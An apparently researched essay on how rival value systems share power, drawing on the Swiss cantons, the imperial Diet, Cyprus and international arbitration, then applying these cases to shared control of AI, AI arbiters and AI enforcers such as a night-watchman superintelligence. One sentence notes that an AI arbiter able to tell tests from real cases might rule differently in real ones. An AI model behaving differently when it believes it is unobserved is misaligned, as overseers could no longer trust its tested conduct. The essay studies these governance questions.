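Factors other than equal representation kept the Confederation together for the 181 years before Aarau. For most of that time, neither side was strong enough to conquer the other. Both sides also earned income from the shared territories that they would have lost by separating, and they had to meet regularly to check the governors' accounts. France paid cantons of both faiths for the right to hire their soldiers, so its ambassadors had a reason to urge peace. Fear of foreign armies also helped. In 1647, as the Thirty Years' War neared the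 border, the cantons planned a joint defense force of up to 36,000 men.

The wars of 1656 and 1712 fit Powell's account of shifting power. Zürich and Bern grew stronger, but the voting rules in the shared lands stayed the same until they won the war of 1712. In 1715 the defeated Catholic cantons made a secret treaty with Louis XIV, hoping to recover what they had lost. In 1847 a majority of the cantons defeated a league of seven Catholic ones in less than a month, and the constitution of 1848 put all the cantons under a common sovereign.

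### Separate voting in the imperial Diet

The Peace of Westphalia had barred Catholics and Protestants from outvoting each other on religious questions in the imperial Diet. This mattered because Catholics had the majority in two of the Diet's three chambers, those of the electors and the princes. When a religious question came up, the Diet could divide by faith, with Catholic and Protestant members meeting separately to settle their own positions before the two groups tried to agree.

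The Diet formally divided only a handful of times before the Empire ended in 1806, because threatening to divide was often enough. In 1758 the emperor wanted to outlaw Frederick II of Prussia for invading Saxony. The Protestant group declared that this needed the consent of both faiths, and the emperor never outlawed him. The group defended its members' interests even though the electors of Saxony, who chaired it, had been Catholic since 1697.

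The main dispute was over which questions counted as religious. The treaty covered religion and any other matter in which the two faiths could not act as one body. Protestants argued that either side could decide which matters qualified. Catholics replied that this would let the Protestants veto anything. Both were right, because a veto limited to religion gives the minority little protection if the majority decides what counts as religion, and has no limit if the minority decides.

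The arrangement caused its worst deadlock in the 1780s, when a quarrel over the religious allegiance of a group of counts who shared one vote kept the Diet nearly at a standstill for about five years. The Empire could survive this because its princes had their own courts, taxes and armies, so ordinary government went on without the Diet.

The Westphalian treaty also set up shared institutions at a smaller scale. It divided the offices of Augsburg and three other cities between Catholics and Lutherans. In Osnabrück, Catholic bishops alternated with Lutheran princes until 1802. These places answered to emperors and courts and had stronger neighbors, so the long survival of their arrangements is weaker evidence about parties with no overlord.

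### Cyprus

Cyprus had more detailed safeguards than the cantons or the Diet, but it lost them within about three years. When the island became independent from Britain in 1960, about four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots, mostly Orthodox Christians, and about 18% were Turkish Cypriots, mostly Muslims. The constitution required a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each of whom could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defense and security. Turkish Cypriots received 30% of the positions in the cabinet, parliament and civil service, and 40% of those in the army. Tax laws needed separate majorities from the Greek and Turkish members of parliament. Each community ran its own schools and religious affairs, and the constitution barred any amendment to its basic articles.

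Greek Cypriots resented quotas larger than the Turkish share of the population, and Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was slow to fill them. In 1961 the Turkish members refused to renew the tax laws. That year the president, Archbishop Makarios, wanted army units that mixed the two communities, but Vice-president Fazıl Küçük wanted separate units and vetoed the plan, so the army never took the form the constitution described. Secret armed groups grew in both communities instead, whereas the weapons that reassured former enemies in Walter's cases were visible to the other side.

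In November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the vetoes and the separate majorities. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. The Turkish Cypriot officials left the government, and the two communities still disagree about whether the officials walked out or the Greek Cypriots forced them out.

Cyprus had three outside guarantors, so the lack of one does not explain the collapse. Greece, Turkey and Britain had promised to uphold the constitution, and each could act alone to restore it if they failed to agree on joint action. Greece and Turkey also kept small forces on the island, but each supported its own community. The Westphalian treaty, by contrast, required Catholic France to protect Lutherans. In 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against Makarios by people who wanted to unite the island with Greece. Turkey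 invaded five days later, citing its right as guarantor, and eventually occupied more than a third of the island. Britain declined to use its military bases there to intervene, and none of the three restored the 1960 constitutional order.

Research by Sambanis, Nils-Christian Bormann and Mark Toukan suggests the problem extends beyond Cyprus. It found that regional autonomy after a civil war was associated with a higher risk of renewed fighting if outsiders had backed the rebels, and a lower risk if they had backed the government. A group with a foreign protector may keep asking for more, and the government may not trust its promises. Power-sharing may need outside help, as many critics say, but help from one side's patron can make the problem worse.

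The Turkish Cypriots had strong vetoes but no region of their own, because in 1960 they lived in towns and villages across the island. When they used a veto, the common government stopped working, and they could not govern themselves in the meantime. A separate region would have required people to move, and the war of 1974 created one by forcing around 200,000 people from their homes. Peace has largely held since then, with Turkish troops in the north and UN peacekeepers between the two sides.

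Cyprus also shows the problem with counting written rules. Sambanis points out that the 1960 constitution is technically still in force, so a leading dataset lists Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as one of the best examples of shared government.

### Shared control of AI systems

Nobody has tried these devices between value systems that depend on advanced AI, so the counterparts here are inferred from the older cases. The closest equivalent of a veto would be an AI system that neither side could retrain or redirect alone. Each side could hold part of a digital key, and the system would accept changes only when both parts were present.

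Such a veto would need a rule for what happens when the two sides disagree. In Cyprus, tax laws lapsed unless both communities renewed them, so refusal did immediate damage. A shared AI system could instead keep running the last version both sides had approved. That would make refusal less useful for blackmail, though an old version might become insecure or out of date. Deadlock would become more common as more communities joined. If each community independently blocked one proposed change in twenty, about 10% of changes would fail with two communities and about 40% with ten.

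Quotas for officials could lose most of their value. Suppose a minority holds 30% of the posts in a ministry, but an AI system that the majority trained makes 95% of the decisions. The minority's officials then make 30% of the remaining 5%, or 1.5% of all decisions. The minority would do better to ask for a say in the system's training and instructions and the right to inspect it for hidden loyalties.

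If two powers merged their AI projects, the weaker power's engineers would be like rebel soldiers serving in a national army. Johnson's results suggest that the weaker power should also insist on a share of command, which here means control over what the joint system learns and who may use it.

Regional autonomy may be the most useful arrangement for a religious minority inside a larger state. A small community with its own data center and power supply could run schools, clinics and family courts under its own rules, without relying on officials from the capital. But if the government could cut off the community's electricity or chip supply, this autonomy would last only as long as the government allowed it.

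Rapid growth makes it hard to decide whether the shares should ever change. Zürich and Bern fought for a new balance partly because the old one no longer matched their strength, and Cyprus had no lawful way to revise its basic terms. Yet regular renegotiation favors the stronger side, as it does in agreements made in stages. One compromise is to revise only the division of income and computing power, while each community keeps a permanent veto over changes to its own worship, schools and means of defense.

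## Arbiters that rule but cannot compel, human and AI

Catholics and Protestants in the Diet of the Holy Roman Empire argued for well over a century about which questions counted as religious, and no outsider could give an answer both would accept. Rivals who expect such disputes can name an arbiter in advance, a person, body or AI system that decides who is right under their agreement. The Empire's courts could ask some princes for troops to enforce their rulings, but an arbiter between great powers would have no one to ask. Its rulings would matter only if they changed what the parties or their neighbors chose to do.

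### What a ruling can change

Two governments may honestly disagree about what happened or what their treaty requires. Posner and Yoo (2005) argue that tribunals help mostly in such cases, by supplying information that one or both sides lack. Each government knows only part of the facts and has a reason to hide whatever would help the other. In the 1920s the United States and the Netherlands both claimed Palmas, an island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States, which based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island centuries earlier. In 1928 a Swiss arbitrator found that the Dutch had governed the island while Spain had not, and ruled that governing it counted for more than discovering it. The United States gave up its claim.

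An arbiter can greatly extend the life of an agreement by settling facts. If an agreement ends the first time one side misreads the other's actions, and the risk of that is 2% a year, it would last 50 years on average. If an arbiter corrected nine in ten of these mistakes and both sides believed it, the average would rise to 500 years.

A ruling can also help other countries act together. Suppose sanctions on a violator work only if at least eight of its ten trading partners join, and each partner, judging alone, has a 70% chance of concluding that there was a breach. The chance that enough of them will join is about 38%. If all ten follow an arbiter who is right nine times in ten, the chance rises to 90%, but when the arbiter is wrong, all ten make the same mistake. Roger Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* builds on Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that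 people settle on because each expects the others to.

Leaders who want to yield can use a ruling as political cover. A president who would lose office for conceding an island in negotiations may stay in office if a court awards the island to the other side.

None of this helps much if the loser expects to do better by fighting. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, either should accept any award above $30 while the odds are even. If one state's chance of winning rises to 80%, war is worth $60 to it, so it has a reason to defy an arbiter who still awards $50 to each. Posner and Yoo point out that a state that defies a ruling may also lose access to arbitration in later disputes. If that access is worth $15 to the stronger state, it will accept an award of $50 but not one of $40. A ruling that gives a holy city wholly to one side is even harder to obey, because the loser gets nothing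 and could expect more from war at even odds.

### The judge at the Champagne fairs

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from Flanders, France and Italy met at a yearly cycle of six fairs in Champagne, in what is now northeastern France. They sometimes promised to deliver goods or pay later, so a merchant could cheat and never come back. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, used the fairs to explain how a judge without police could keep traders honest.

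In their model each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders each earn 1, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and two traders who cheat each other earn nothing. No two traders meet twice. If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, traders could boycott the cheats, but that knowledge is hard to gather in a large community. If nobody knows anything about a partner's past, everyone cheats.

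The judge solves this by keeping a short record of unpaid judgments. Before trading, each merchant pays a fee to ask whether the other has any. A merchant who asked and was then cheated may complain, at a cost, and the judge awards damages. The cheater can refuse to pay, but the judge records the unpaid judgment, and from then on nobody will trade with him.

Each step has to be worth a merchant's while. Merchants ask because those who don't cannot complain later and can expect others to cheat them. Victims complain if the damages they receive cover the cost of complaining. A cheater pays if

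(1 − *Q*) × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ *F*,

where *Q* is the fee for asking, *F* is what paying the damages costs him, and *δ* is his discount factor. The left side is the value of his future trade. *F* also has to be at least as large as the extra profit from cheating, or cheating and paying would be a good business.

These conditions can hold even when cheating is very tempting. Suppose cheating earns 7, asking costs a third of a unit, complaining costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. With a *δ* of 0.9, a cheater's future trade is worth 6, so he is just willing to pay damages that cost him 6, which cancel his extra profit. The victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. If *δ* falls to 0.8, future trade is worth only about 2.7, so the cheater keeps his gains and leaves the fairs for good.

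Milgrom and colleagues mostly assume that the judge is honest. They also consider a dishonest judge who threatens to ruin honest merchants' records unless they pay him, and show that the system can survive some such threats because the judge's business is valuable and depends on his reputation.

The real fairs had judges with much more power. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds public courts at every level in the historical record. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts and appointed special wardens for the fairs, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, fine merchants and jail them. Towns and a priory also ran courts, and the fees they earned from foreign merchants gave them a reason to judge fairly.

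That history undermines the model's main example but does not refute its logic. The counts also relied on exclusion where they could not use force. When men from Piacenza robbed merchants in Italy in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzans from his fairs unless the victims received compensation.

The model also depends on a large market. Exclusion hurts a merchant because he loses the chance to trade with hundreds of others, and the judge's records are useful because those others wouldn't otherwise know what he did. Two great powers already know how they have treated each other, and neither has many possible replacements for the other. Such a record would be more useful among many middling states or communities, none of which could take over the system.

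### Iceland's courts without an executive

Medieval Iceland's courts issued rulings that no official enforced. From about 930, the island's free men met each summer at the Althing, an assembly that made laws and held courts, but Iceland had no king, army or police. A man who won a lawsuit had to carry out the judgment himself, with help from his kin and his chieftain. A defendant who ignored the judgment could become an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without owing compensation. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could hand it to a stronger man, so even a poor farmer had some chance of redress.

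Around the year 1000, Christians and pagans at the Althing each declared that they would no longer live under the other's law. They left the decision to Thorgeir, the lawspeaker, who recited and interpreted the law and was himself a pagan. Ari Thorgilsson, a priest who wrote Iceland's first history more than a century later, recounts that Thorgeir lay under his cloak for a day and a night. Before announcing his decision, Thorgeir persuaded both sides that the country must have one law. He then ruled that everyone must be baptized, but that people could still sacrifice to the old gods in secret, eat horsemeat and abandon unwanted infants.

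The pagans accepted a ruling that went mostly against them, though Thorgeir could not have forced it on anyone. He was a pagan himself, so it was hard to accuse him of favoring the Christians. Iceland also depended on trade with Norway, and the pagans knew that the Norwegian king was threatening Icelanders there over their religion. The concessions the ruling gave them lasted only a few years before the Christian majority abolished them, and the pagans had no way to appeal.

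Iceland's courts worked while several dozen chieftains held power. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families had collected most of the chieftaincies, and a judgment against one of them had little effect unless another was willing to fight to enforce it. After some forty years of civil war, in which several leaders sought the Norwegian king's support, the Icelanders swore allegiance to him in 1262–64 and agreed to pay him taxes in return for peace. The system had lasted more than three centuries, but it depended on a rough balance of power that the courts could not maintain.

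### An award that a great power obeyed, and one that led to the brink of war

During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy. One of them, the *Alabama*, captured or sank more than sixty Union ships, and afterwards the United States demanded compensation. Some American politicians also wanted Britain to hand over Canada, or to pay for prolonging the war, which could have cost it billions of dollars. In 1871 the two countries agreed to submit the dispute to five arbitrators. Each country named one, and the king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil named the rest.

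In 1872 the arbitrators rejected the American claim that Britain owed damages for prolonging the war, then awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator dissented, but Britain paid the next year. The sum was roughly 4% of the government's yearly revenue, and a war would have cost far more and endangered Canada. In the treaty that set up the tribunal, Britain had also accepted rules on the duties of neutral countries, which conceded much of the case before the hearing began. A few years later the United States likewise paid the $5.5 million that another commission under the same treaty had awarded to Britain for fishing rights.

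Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration under the British crown, with five judges from the International Court of Justice as the tribunal. In 1977 the tribunal awarded all three islands to Chile. Argentina's military government declared the award void in January 1978, and by December its forces were preparing to invade. Pope John Paul II sent an envoy, and both governments accepted the pope's mediation.

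The judges had to interpret an 1881 boundary treaty, which left them little room for compromise, but the pope could trade land for rights at sea. His 1980 proposal left the islands with Chile and gave Argentina rights in the waters to the east. Chile accepted, but Argentina's generals did not. In 1984, after Argentina had lost the Falklands War to Britain and returned to democracy, more than 80% of its voters approved a similar treaty.

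The case suggests that a flexible settlement can succeed where a legal award fails, but a change of government probably mattered as much as the pope's terms. Both countries were also overwhelmingly Catholic, which gave the pope an advantage that few arbiters between rival value systems would have.

### The record of the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides consent, though a state may consent in advance. The winner can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) report in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the Council has never done so.

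The table combines figures from their article with counts from Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* and Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). Interim orders protect the parties' rights until the Court reaches a judgment.

| Decisions | How often states obeyed |
|---|---|
| ICJ judgments, 1946–1987 | 80% in full |
| ICJ judgments, 1987–2004 | 60% in full |
| ICJ judgments of about the last decade that required some action | 5 of 13 in full, 4 in part, 4 not at all |
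| ICJ interim orders since 2001 | About 50% |
| Final rulings by tribunals under the law of the sea | 14 of 15 |

These figures are rough. The first two come from Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004), which notes that a government's declarations may not match its conduct and that a judgment's effects may appear only years later. Some of the judgments that Webb counts as ignored were only months old. The Court has also begun to take more of the cases that governments care about most, which would lower compliance even if states were no less law-abiding than before.

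Consent probably makes the record look better, since states can keep many of their most important quarrels out of court. Tumonis (2014) warns against concluding from the success of a few regional or specialized courts that courts in general can settle disputes between states. How a state gave its consent, though, seems to matter little to whether it complies. Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, disputes the common view that states defy the Court when their consent was weak, and Webb reports that earlier studies found little or no link. That is mildly encouraging for a settlement that names its arbiter decades before one is needed.

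Governments take more care over procedure than substance. Since 2001 they have filed every compliance report the Court ordered but obeyed only about half of its interim orders. Even a government that ignores a ruling apparently prefers to offer an explanation, which other states can then check.

### When strong states obey

Russia has both settled and defied international rulings. In 2017 a tribunal ordered it to pay the Netherlands 5.4 million euros over its seizure of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship. Russia had refused to take part in the case but agreed to a settlement in 2019. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and the Kremlin rejected the order immediately. China dismissed a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea as "null and void". The United States rejected the ICJ's 1986 judgment that it had broken international law by supporting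 rebels in Nicaragua, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

Stronger states have sometimes given up territory after losing in court. In 1994 the ICJ awarded the Aouzou Strip, in the Sahara, to Chad, and Libya withdrew its troops within months, though later reports described a continuing Libyan presence. Libya had already largely lost its war against Chad in 1987, so the ruling required it to give up little that it could have kept by force. In 2002 the Court awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon. Nigeria, which is much larger, resisted at first but agreed to a full settlement in 2006, after mediation by the UN secretary-general. Nigeria also gained from the ruling, because the Court had accepted its position on the sea boundary and much of the land boundary.

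Clear and narrow rulings seem easier to obey. Webb suggests that states comply well with law-of-the-sea rulings because these often concern one technical question, such as where a boundary runs. By contrast, when the ICJ ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan ships in Nicaragua's waters, Colombia replied that the Court had not ordered its navy to leave.

Domestic institutions can carry out a ruling or block it. India's Supreme Court ended criminal proceedings against two Italian marines after a tribunal ruled that they had immunity. President George W. Bush told state courts to obey an International Court of Justice judgment on Mexican prisoners who had not received consular help. But the U.S. Supreme Court held that the judgment did not bind the state courts, and Texas executed one of the prisoners.

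Garay and colleagues argue that states owe compliance with ICJ decisions to the whole international community, so any country could lawfully penalize a state that ignores one. Such penalties would make the Court more like the judge at the fairs, whose records let strangers learn whom to avoid. The penalties would still be weakest against states whose trade others depend on.

### An AI model as the agreed judge

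Forethought suggests that AI could arbitrate even moral questions. In its example, Ava would be much more motivated to do good if moral realism were true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. Ben's motivation does not depend on this. They could agree that Ben will give Ava resources if moral realism turns out to be true, and Ava will give Ben resources if it does not. Both would gain, but they need someone to declare the result.

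Ava and Ben would choose a model, perhaps one that does not exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree on the wording of the question, the date to ask it, and the tests of fairness, openness and rigor the model must pass. On that date the model would review the state of the debate, do its own reasoning, and rule for Ava, rule for Ben or cancel the deal. Forethought thinks such a model might be more impartial than a person, because it would have no personal ties to either side, its biases would be easier to inspect, and it could have a record of answering many similar questions fairly.

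The arbiter does not have to be perfect. Suppose realism is equally likely to be true or false. Ava would receive 100 units if it is true and give up 150 if it is false, and each unit is worth three times as much to her if it is true. Ben values units the same in either case. The table shows what the deal is worth to each of them if the arbiter errs equally often in both directions.

| Chance that the model rules wrongly | Ava's expected gain | Ben's expected gain |
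|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 25 |
| 10% | 50 | 25 |
| 20% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 0 | 25 |

Only Ava has a reason to insist on an accurate model. Ben gains just as much from a careless one, and more from one biased against moral realism. Forethought accepts that choosing the model and wording would itself become a negotiation, and Ava and Ben's different incentives are a reason to expect a hard one.

Rival faiths may refuse to submit questions of doctrine to an AI arbiter. A believer who holds that scripture outranks human reasoning is unlikely to let a machine's reasoning overrule it. The Peace of Westphalia avoided this problem with its 1624 rule, which depended on facts, not on who was right about the Mass. An AI arbiter would probably be most useful for factual questions, such as whether a government has closed a minority's schools or diverted its share of computing power.

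Forethought designed the proposal for private parties, who could leave the stakes with a third party or go to court. Forethought expects great powers to rely on other mechanisms, because an AI model's ruling against one of them would have no more force than a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

### When events overtake the terms

Agreements made before advanced AI arrives may make little sense afterwards. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe for the AI governance research group GovAI, examines how existing law handles this problem. When the parties know the possible futures but not which will happen, they can write a term for each. Writing terms is harder when they cannot list the possible futures, or when the future would look strange to anyone drafting today.

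O'Keefe proposes leaving some decisions to people who will know more, while limiting in advance what they can decide. Lawyers already have several ways to do this. An option lets one party decide later whether to accept an offer that the other cannot withdraw. Some legal doctrines release parties when circumstances change drastically. A contract can also use a broad standard, require the parties to renegotiate after certain events, or send disputes to a third party whose decision binds them.

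Broad standards need a judge to decide whether they have been met. The French crown promised to demolish the fort outside La Rochelle "in reasonable time". An arbiter could have ruled on whether it was keeping that promise, and the Huguenots' allies would then have known whether the king was in breach.

Flexible terms also favor whoever has grown stronger. A power that has pulled ahead will be tempted to argue that the world has changed too much for an even split to apply, and that argument will often sound plausible. O'Keefe has acknowledged that rigid terms may be better when a powerful party could exploit flexibility in this way. Forethought proposes something like a release clause, which would let a future model cancel a deal that was unwise from the start. The model would have to distinguish deals that were mistakes from deals that a party regrets only because it lost.

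### AI judges in experiments and in practice

In 2025 Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make it behave more like the judges, with little success.

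Other experiments found AI judgments less consistent. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, found in 2025 that models' interpretations of legal language depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt, so a lawyer or judge could try several wordings and report the most convenient answer. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that leading models of the time sometimes changed their answer when they were asked the same legal question again.

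The choice of model matters too. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. Each model received the same files and rules the human jurors had used. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' total. At those rates, a company facing a thousand disputes would lose about 30 with one model and 141 with the other, so it would have good reason to name its preferred model in the contract.

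A newer version of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, also ruled differently from Opus 4.7 in 11 of the 99 cases, and ten of those changes favored the company. In one case, a customer disputed a $60 charge on a card unused since 2022. Opus 4.7 found a strong sign of fraud. Opus 4.8 found the company's defense weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim. Both positions are reasonable, and the parties had not specified which one to apply. Two powers that agreed to use "the latest model" would therefore be agreeing to rules that its developer could change with each release.

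The test measured disagreement rather than accuracy because nobody knew the right answers. Its organizers recommend large panels of different models, which resemble the human juries that their own company, Kleros, provides. If three models each err independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 2.8%. But models that learned from similar texts may share a bias, and a majority vote would preserve it.

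Commercial services have started with simple cases. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided only on documents. Both sides must choose it, and the human arbitrators on these cases are trained to review its analysis (AAA, 2025). The association says the system is "not yet" suited to complex or subjective cases. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes a governance committee and a pilot in which arbitrators criticized how the system identified claims and weighed evidence. Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* covers a second service, which uses several models to assess the facts of a case.

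Some proposals would give the AI less discretion. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Quantum on Autopilot*, the parties write damages formulas into their contract, a human tribunal decides who was at fault, and the AI only calculates the amount. Great powers could use the same arrangement to divide future growth, and would then argue about the data instead of the judge.

All these services rely on a state whose courts can make the loser pay, and it is uncertain whether courts can do so when no human was involved in the award. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans 2026) concludes that American courts cannot enforce such awards under current law and proposes reforms, while other lawyers think the law already lets parties choose an AI arbitrator.

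### From refund claims to rival creeds

Customers and companies that dispute a $60 charge accept the same law and idea of money, but two churches may disagree about what counts as harm, whose testimony deserves belief, and whether a neutral standpoint exists. An AI model that rules consistently on contracts could still favor one creed in ways its makers never notice, because they share its assumptions.

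The parties could test for this by running mock disputes with the names exchanged, so that in one version Hindus have blocked a road to a mosque and in the other Muslims have blocked a road to a temple. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a small bias, such as a model ruling for one side 55% of the time and for the other 50%, the testers would need about 1,600 separate disputes for each side. No human judge could hear that many, but a model could finish them in a day.

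Testing an AI arbiter by reversing the parties' names only detects favoritism toward a group. If a model ranks equal treatment above religious schools, it will do so for Hindus and Muslims alike and pass the test, even though both communities lose to a secular government. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to rank such values, which may be what they are fighting about. A model that could distinguish tests from real cases might also rule differently in the real ones.

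### Why powerful states refused impartial humans

Impartial judges were available in many of the cases that went badly. Argentina agreed to arbitration by five judges from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), then defied their ruling. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction in advance. These governments expected to do better through bargaining or force, and a fairer judge would not have changed that.

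The best reply is that AI could do things no human arbiter can, however fair. Human inspectors are hard for states to accept because they remember what they see. A state might let an AI system examine its secret laboratories if the system could report only whether the state was complying, and both sides could then watch its memory being erased. Forethought lists verification that does not reveal compromising information among the things advanced AI might make possible. States would have to trust the system, but they could examine it in advance and destroy it afterwards.

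Speed matters too. Webb describes judgments that took years to produce any result, and by then a rival whose output doubles every month would be beyond reach. An AI arbiter could rule on thousands of small complaints within hours, while each one was still easy to put right.

Testing an arbiter can prove that it is fair, but it can also show each side how the arbiter will probably rule on that side's case, and the likely loser will then refuse to appear. This is a reason to choose the model and the questions before either side knows which disputes will arise.

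A state that expects to seize everything will still ignore the ruling, but the ruling can change how many others will help it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would break a treaty. If such agents ran much of a state's army and administration, and accepted an arbiter's reading of the treaty, a ruling could leave a government without the staff to carry out a breach. In Forethought's example, a party that values the logarithm of its holdings breaks an even split only if its chance of taking everything is above about 92%. If a ruling turned enough allies, officials and machines against that party to lower its chance from 95% to 90%, it would keep the deal, though a party that values every unit equally would still break it.

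## AI systems given the force to uphold a settlement

A power that expects to win everything can ignore an arbiter. To stop it, the parties could give an AI system its own weapons and have it act against whoever breaks the settlement. If that system were stronger than any of them, it would be a common sovereign.

Rivals have rarely given a shared force of human soldiers the power to uphold a settlement. Forethought points out that capturing a world police force strong enough to matter would be "the highest-stakes game in town". It thinks AI could change this because the parties would design the enforcer together and could, in principle, verify its goals and make them tamper-proof.

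### What the proposals would build

In Forethought's version, the United States and China would create an impartial military with enough force to deter either from breaking their deal. AI systems would control this military, enforce the terms and "otherwise maintain order". Maintaining order could mean stopping terrorists or putting down a revolt inside one of the two countries.

Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more detailed proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the term "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. Neyman wants an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to do the same among countries, perhaps as the centerpiece of a treaty between the United States and China. The proposal assumes that researchers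 have already learned how to align such a system, meaning how to make it pursue the aims that people intend.

The watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and large bioterror attacks, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn it that the attack could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. The watchman would also stop others from building a comparable superintelligence that it had not checked. It would keep improving itself and allow stronger AI systems as it became more capable, so that it did not hold everyone else back forever.

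Neyman adds duties well beyond keeping the peace. The watchman would block extortion, stop governments from using AI to make dictatorships permanent, and prevent early claims to space. On space, Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 that gave England the whole galaxy beyond Earth in exchange for land in Canada. People today would have good reason to reject it, since the governments of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were trading.

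A reader who replied to Neyman called some of these ideas poison pills. Most bargaining involves some leverage, so a government could not easily know which tactics the watchman would forbid. Few governments would willingly give up war as a last resort. Each added duty gives the major powers another reason not to sign.

If the two powers cannot trust one system, Neyman suggests that each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchman everyone else. The idea resembles the Westphalian guarantee, which made Catholic France a protector of German Lutherans. It could also give a persecuted minority a protector that its own government did not build. But the American watchman might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese watchman tried to block it, and Neyman leaves open which would prevail. The two powers would then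 be back to mutual deterrence, now run by AI systems.

| Arrangement | Who builds it | What it may do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint enforcer (Forethought) | Both powers together | Enforce the deal and maintain order | Ideally nobody, since it is meant to be tamper-proof |
| Single night watchman (Neyman) | One leading power or a coalition | Prevent war, mass killing, rival superintelligences, extortion and early claims to space | The major powers by consensus |
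| Two night watchmen (Neyman) | Each power builds one | Each oversees the other power's side | Probably its builder, unless the other side can inspect it |
| One AI pursuing a compromise | Both powers, or their AI systems | Decide how to use shared resources | Only those who kept a way to do so |

### Merging instead of policing

In the last and most ambitious arrangement in the table, the parties would stop acting separately and have a single AI system pursue a compromise between their aims. Suppose two communities share 10,000 units of resources, and each values only what serves its own aims. If they split the units evenly, each gets 5,000. The AI could also look for uses that serve both communities, such as curing diseases that each considers it a duty to cure. If shared uses satisfied each community 70% as well as spending on its own aims, the AI could put everything into them and give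 each the equivalent of 7,000 units. At 40%, the communities would do better to divide the resources.

The designers would have to choose the AI's objective carefully. Suppose they told it to maximize the sum of the two communities' values, weighted 51% to 49%. If both communities valued every unit equally and had no uses in common, the AI would spend everything on the first. Maximizing the product of the two values avoids this, because the product is zero if either community gets nothing. With equal weights, the product is largest when each gets 5,000 units.

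Describing what each community wants is a harder problem. Many churches that defended slavery in 1800 condemned it by 1900. If the parties fix the description when they sign, the AI will keep serving a version of the creed that members may have abandoned. But if communities can revise the description, each has a reason to exaggerate, since a church could gain by insisting that the shared uses hardly satisfy it.

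Forethought also describes a slower kind of merging, in which rivals centralize functions that both already perform and so come to rely on each other. Its example is the European Union, whose members gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the founding members were all democracies and American troops protected them from the strongest outside threat.

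Rivals could start by merging their AI research. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI together. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues for beginning early, because governments will probably recognize the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, and until then each has a reason to strike first. The paper recommends a single AI program under multilateral oversight that each government can verify.

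Rivals might also arrive at a shared enforcer through small steps that nobody planned as a whole. As governments automate their armies and economies, leaders will take advice from AI systems they already trust to run important things. Those systems may recommend a limited deal, which only has to look better than the alternative, such as a preemptive war or defeat within months. A party satisfied with its share would then have reason to permanently disable more weapons, because a later contest could only endanger what it had.

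The settlement would reflect who held power at signing. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than countries, a few people could divide the world among themselves. Rapid change could also make a deal less likely, since a government that thinks it has only months left may attack before negotiators finish.

### Why a machine might outlast a human guarantor

Human guarantors often failed for ordinary reasons. Haile Selassie lost his throne, and Louis XIV did not share the aims of his grandfather, Henry IV. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make it feasible to overcome past causes of institutional instability, including foreign intervention, aging and death, and technological or social change.

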